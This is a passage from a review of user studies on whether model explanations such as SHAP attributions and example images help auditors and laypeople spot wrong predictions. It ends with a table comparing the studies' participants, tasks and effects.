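A fault that recurs across a model's predictions is much easier to detect than a single wrong prediction, because an auditor can look for it in many charts. Suppose an oddity appears in 60% of the charts from a faulty model and in 40% of those from a sound one. An auditor who relies on one chart will identify the model correctly 60% of the time. With 25 independent charts, an auditor who goes by the majority will be correct about 85% of the time. However, charts for other applicants do not show whether a particular applicant will repay.

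Chen, Johnson and colleagues explain that a question about a model has the same answer for every case, while a question about a single prediction must be answered separately for each case. A faulty model may still be right about most applicants, and a sound one will be wrong about some. A developer who finds the fault can repair the data, but an auditor cannot tell from the fault alone which predictions to reject.

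Amarasinghe and colleagues describe another favourable result, from a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk of dangerously low oxygen levels. The anaesthetists did better with a model's prediction and SHAP values than with their own knowledge alone. However, they never saw the prediction without the SHAP values, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction.

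### Similar examples instead of attributions

Laypeople may find it easier to compare a case with examples than to interpret the amounts in an attribution. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 online participants who judged a model's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. The model was wrong about half of the 36 digits. For each one, participants saw the handwritten image and three training images of the digit the model predicted.

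One group saw the training images most similar to the handwritten digit. If the model mistakes a badly written 4 for a 5, these images tend to be 5s that look like the badly written 4, so the error looks reasonable. The other group saw images that were more typical of the predicted digit, which made a mismatch easier to notice.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Most similar examples | More typical examples |
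|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |

Participants gave higher ratings to predictions they considered more correct. Typical examples lowered the rating of wrong predictions by 0.34 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and left the rating of right predictions almost unchanged. Participants therefore became better at telling the two apart, rather than just more sceptical. Ford and Keane also report that participants made faster and more accurate judgements.

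This is the clearest improvement in detecting errors among the experiments with laypeople, but it does not show that examples work better than attributions. Both groups saw examples, and nobody saw SHAP bars or judged the digits without help. The method also used attributions, from LIME and a relative of SHAP, to find the parts of an image that are typical of each digit, but participants saw the resulting examples instead of the attribution amounts.

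The examples were also images of known digits, so they taught people who could not read Kannada what the predicted digit should look like, which an attribution chart does not do. Seeing three past borrowers who defaulted would help a loan auditor less, because identical applicants can have different outcomes, while the shape of a digit usually determines what it is.

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey that includes user studies with non-experts, explanations based on rules or examples often increased people's reliance on predictions even when the predictions were wrong. The survey describes individual studies without combining their results into one estimate. Ford and Keane's experiment suggests that the choice of examples is one reason for such findings, since their two groups saw the same kind of explanation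 and differed only in which examples the software chose.

### The experiments side by side

Several of the experiments lack a figure for the share of wrong predictions. In the fraud studies, the model gave a score but no verdict, so the table lists the share of cases that were fraudulent instead.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Comparison | Wrong predictions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
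| Jesus and colleagues, 2021 | 3 fraud analysts (domain professionals) | accept or decline payments | score alone | no verdicts; about 50% fraud | accuracy 51.0% with score, 56.5% with TreeInterpreter, 59.7% with SHAP; gains not significant |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, 2024 | the same 3 analysts | accept, decline or pass on payments | score alone; meaningless explanations | no verdicts; 15% fraud | no significant change in lost revenue or accuracy; slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter; more confident |
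| Weerts and colleagues, 2019, first experiment | 102 students of machine learning | judge positive predictions of income | same cases without SHAP | not reported | accuracy 59% without SHAP, 61% with it; not significant |
| Weerts and colleagues, 2019, second experiment | 57 people, mostly with machine-learning training | judge predictions of school results | other cases without SHAP | not reported | no significant change; imprecise estimate |
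| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, 2026 | 37 people, including 5 fraud analysts; many with machine-learning training | judge risk in five datasets | no explanation | not reported | no significant change in accuracy; clearly higher confidence with three of eight definitions |
| Dinu and colleagues, 2020 | 796 online workers (laypeople) | choose the more accurate of two models | random bars | does not apply | 54.8% correct with random bars, 61.6% with SHAP |
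| Ford and Keane, 2025 | 98 online participants (laypeople) | judge readings of unfamiliar digits | differently chosen examples | 50% | wrong predictions rated 2.49 instead of 2.83 out of 5 |
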